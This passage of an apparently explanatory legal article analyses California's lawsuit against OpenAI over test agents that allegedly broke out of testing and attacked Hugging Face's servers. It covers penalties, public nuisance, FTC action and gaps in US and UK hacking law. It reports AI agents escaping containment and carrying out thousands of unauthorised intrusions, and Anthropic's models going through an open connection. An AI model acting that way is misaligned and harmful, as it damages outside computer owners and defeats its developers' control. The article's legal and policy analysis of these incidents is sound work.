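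A claim based on OpenAI's public statements is probably the stronger one. People made those statements, just as people made Cruise's false crash report, so the court doesn't have to decide whose act the intrusion was. The claim also partly makes up for the lack of detailed rules like those for trading software, because OpenAI had told the public how it would monitor its test agents. But other AI companies may respond by promising less.

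Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI's foundation and its main company are the two defendants, so the total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control, they would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions he alleges in the attack on Hugging Face, they would owe $88 million. A court could also count misleading statements. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted Johnson & Johnson's deceptive communications individually and reached a penalty of more than $300 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the practices he is challenging.

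#### Public nuisance

Bonta also claims that OpenAI's testing endangers the public as a whole, and he asks the court to order the company to remove the danger. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable on this basis for promoting lead paint for use in homes, but required proof that they had actually known it was hazardous. A similar standard would suit Bonta much better than the CFAA's, because he would have to prove that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous, not that it knew about any particular intrusion. He alleges that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

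OpenAI could answer that breaking into a company's servers harms that company and not the public, just as burglaries harm the owners of particular houses. Bonta anticipates this in his complaint by listing other alleged targets, including public information websites and foreign government databases of health information, and by arguing that anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer is at risk. A judge may also ask whether the danger still exists. OpenAI says it has isolated its tests more strictly and improved its monitoring, but Bonta alleges that outsiders cannot check the extent of the risk because OpenAI has withheld information.

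Headwaters Wire dates his investigative subpoena to 30 September. He says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, OpenAI has cooperated much less than Cruise did, though Cruise was negotiating over a criminal charge.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and new safeguards, and said the company had dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

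The comparison with other laboratories is a reasonable complaint about fairness, especially as Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed intrusions. It is weaker as a legal defence, because a whole industry can be careless, and it doesn't rebut the claim about broken promises, which concerns what OpenAI said about itself. The intrusions also differ, because Anthropic's models went through a connection left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out after its staff had seen warnings. No ruling in California's case is known.

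### Other investigations

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion in August, and other states have asked the company to preserve its documents, according to Axios. Florida has cited the intrusions in its request to halt OpenAI's development of new models.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed by the end of September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. It has since confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and has demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone intended harm. Some experts Johnson interviewed suggested that it could treat unauthorised hacking by agents as such a practice and fine the developers.

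A fine is less likely than that suggests, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first violation of its basic ban on unfair and deceptive practices. More typically, the company would agree to a binding settlement that required better testing and would face fines if it broke the agreement. The FTC would also have to connect the intrusions to consumers, which is easier for a misleading promise about safety than for an attack on another company's servers. The FTC is not known to have brought a case against any of the companies over the intrusions.

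### Changing the hacking laws

British prosecutors would have much the same trouble as American ones. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if he knows that the access is unauthorised. The intent doesn't have to concern any particular computer, so it wouldn't matter that a tester had never heard of the victim. But a tester who thought his agent would attack only a simulation would not know that the access was unauthorised.

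Section 3 also makes it an offence to be reckless about damaging a computer, but again only if the person knows at the time that the act is unauthorised. The new English rule that makes companies guilty of their senior managers' crimes doesn't fill the gap either, because a senior manager would first have to commit a crime.

A legislature could close the gap by making it an offence to run software while aware of a serious and unjustified risk that it will break into other people's computers. This would fit the allegations against OpenAI fairly well. It would probably not cover Anthropic's first incidents, because Anthropic's staff did not know that the environment was connected to the internet. It would cover a company that discovered such a connection and kept testing.

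Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could partly meet that objection by writing the offence for all software, but the offence would then also cover a student whose experimental program got loose or a security researcher whose scanning tool went too far. The Justice Department has spent years moving away from charging researchers who act in good faith. Limiting the offence to serious damage would exclude most of these cases, along with Anthropic's and OpenAI's smaller intrusions.

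Congress is not known to have passed any such change. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the AI companies have been asking for the opposite, a "liability exemption", which he told lawmakers he opposed. An exemption broad enough to override state law could end LASST's and California's lawsuits before any court decides whether OpenAI is legally responsible for what its agents did.
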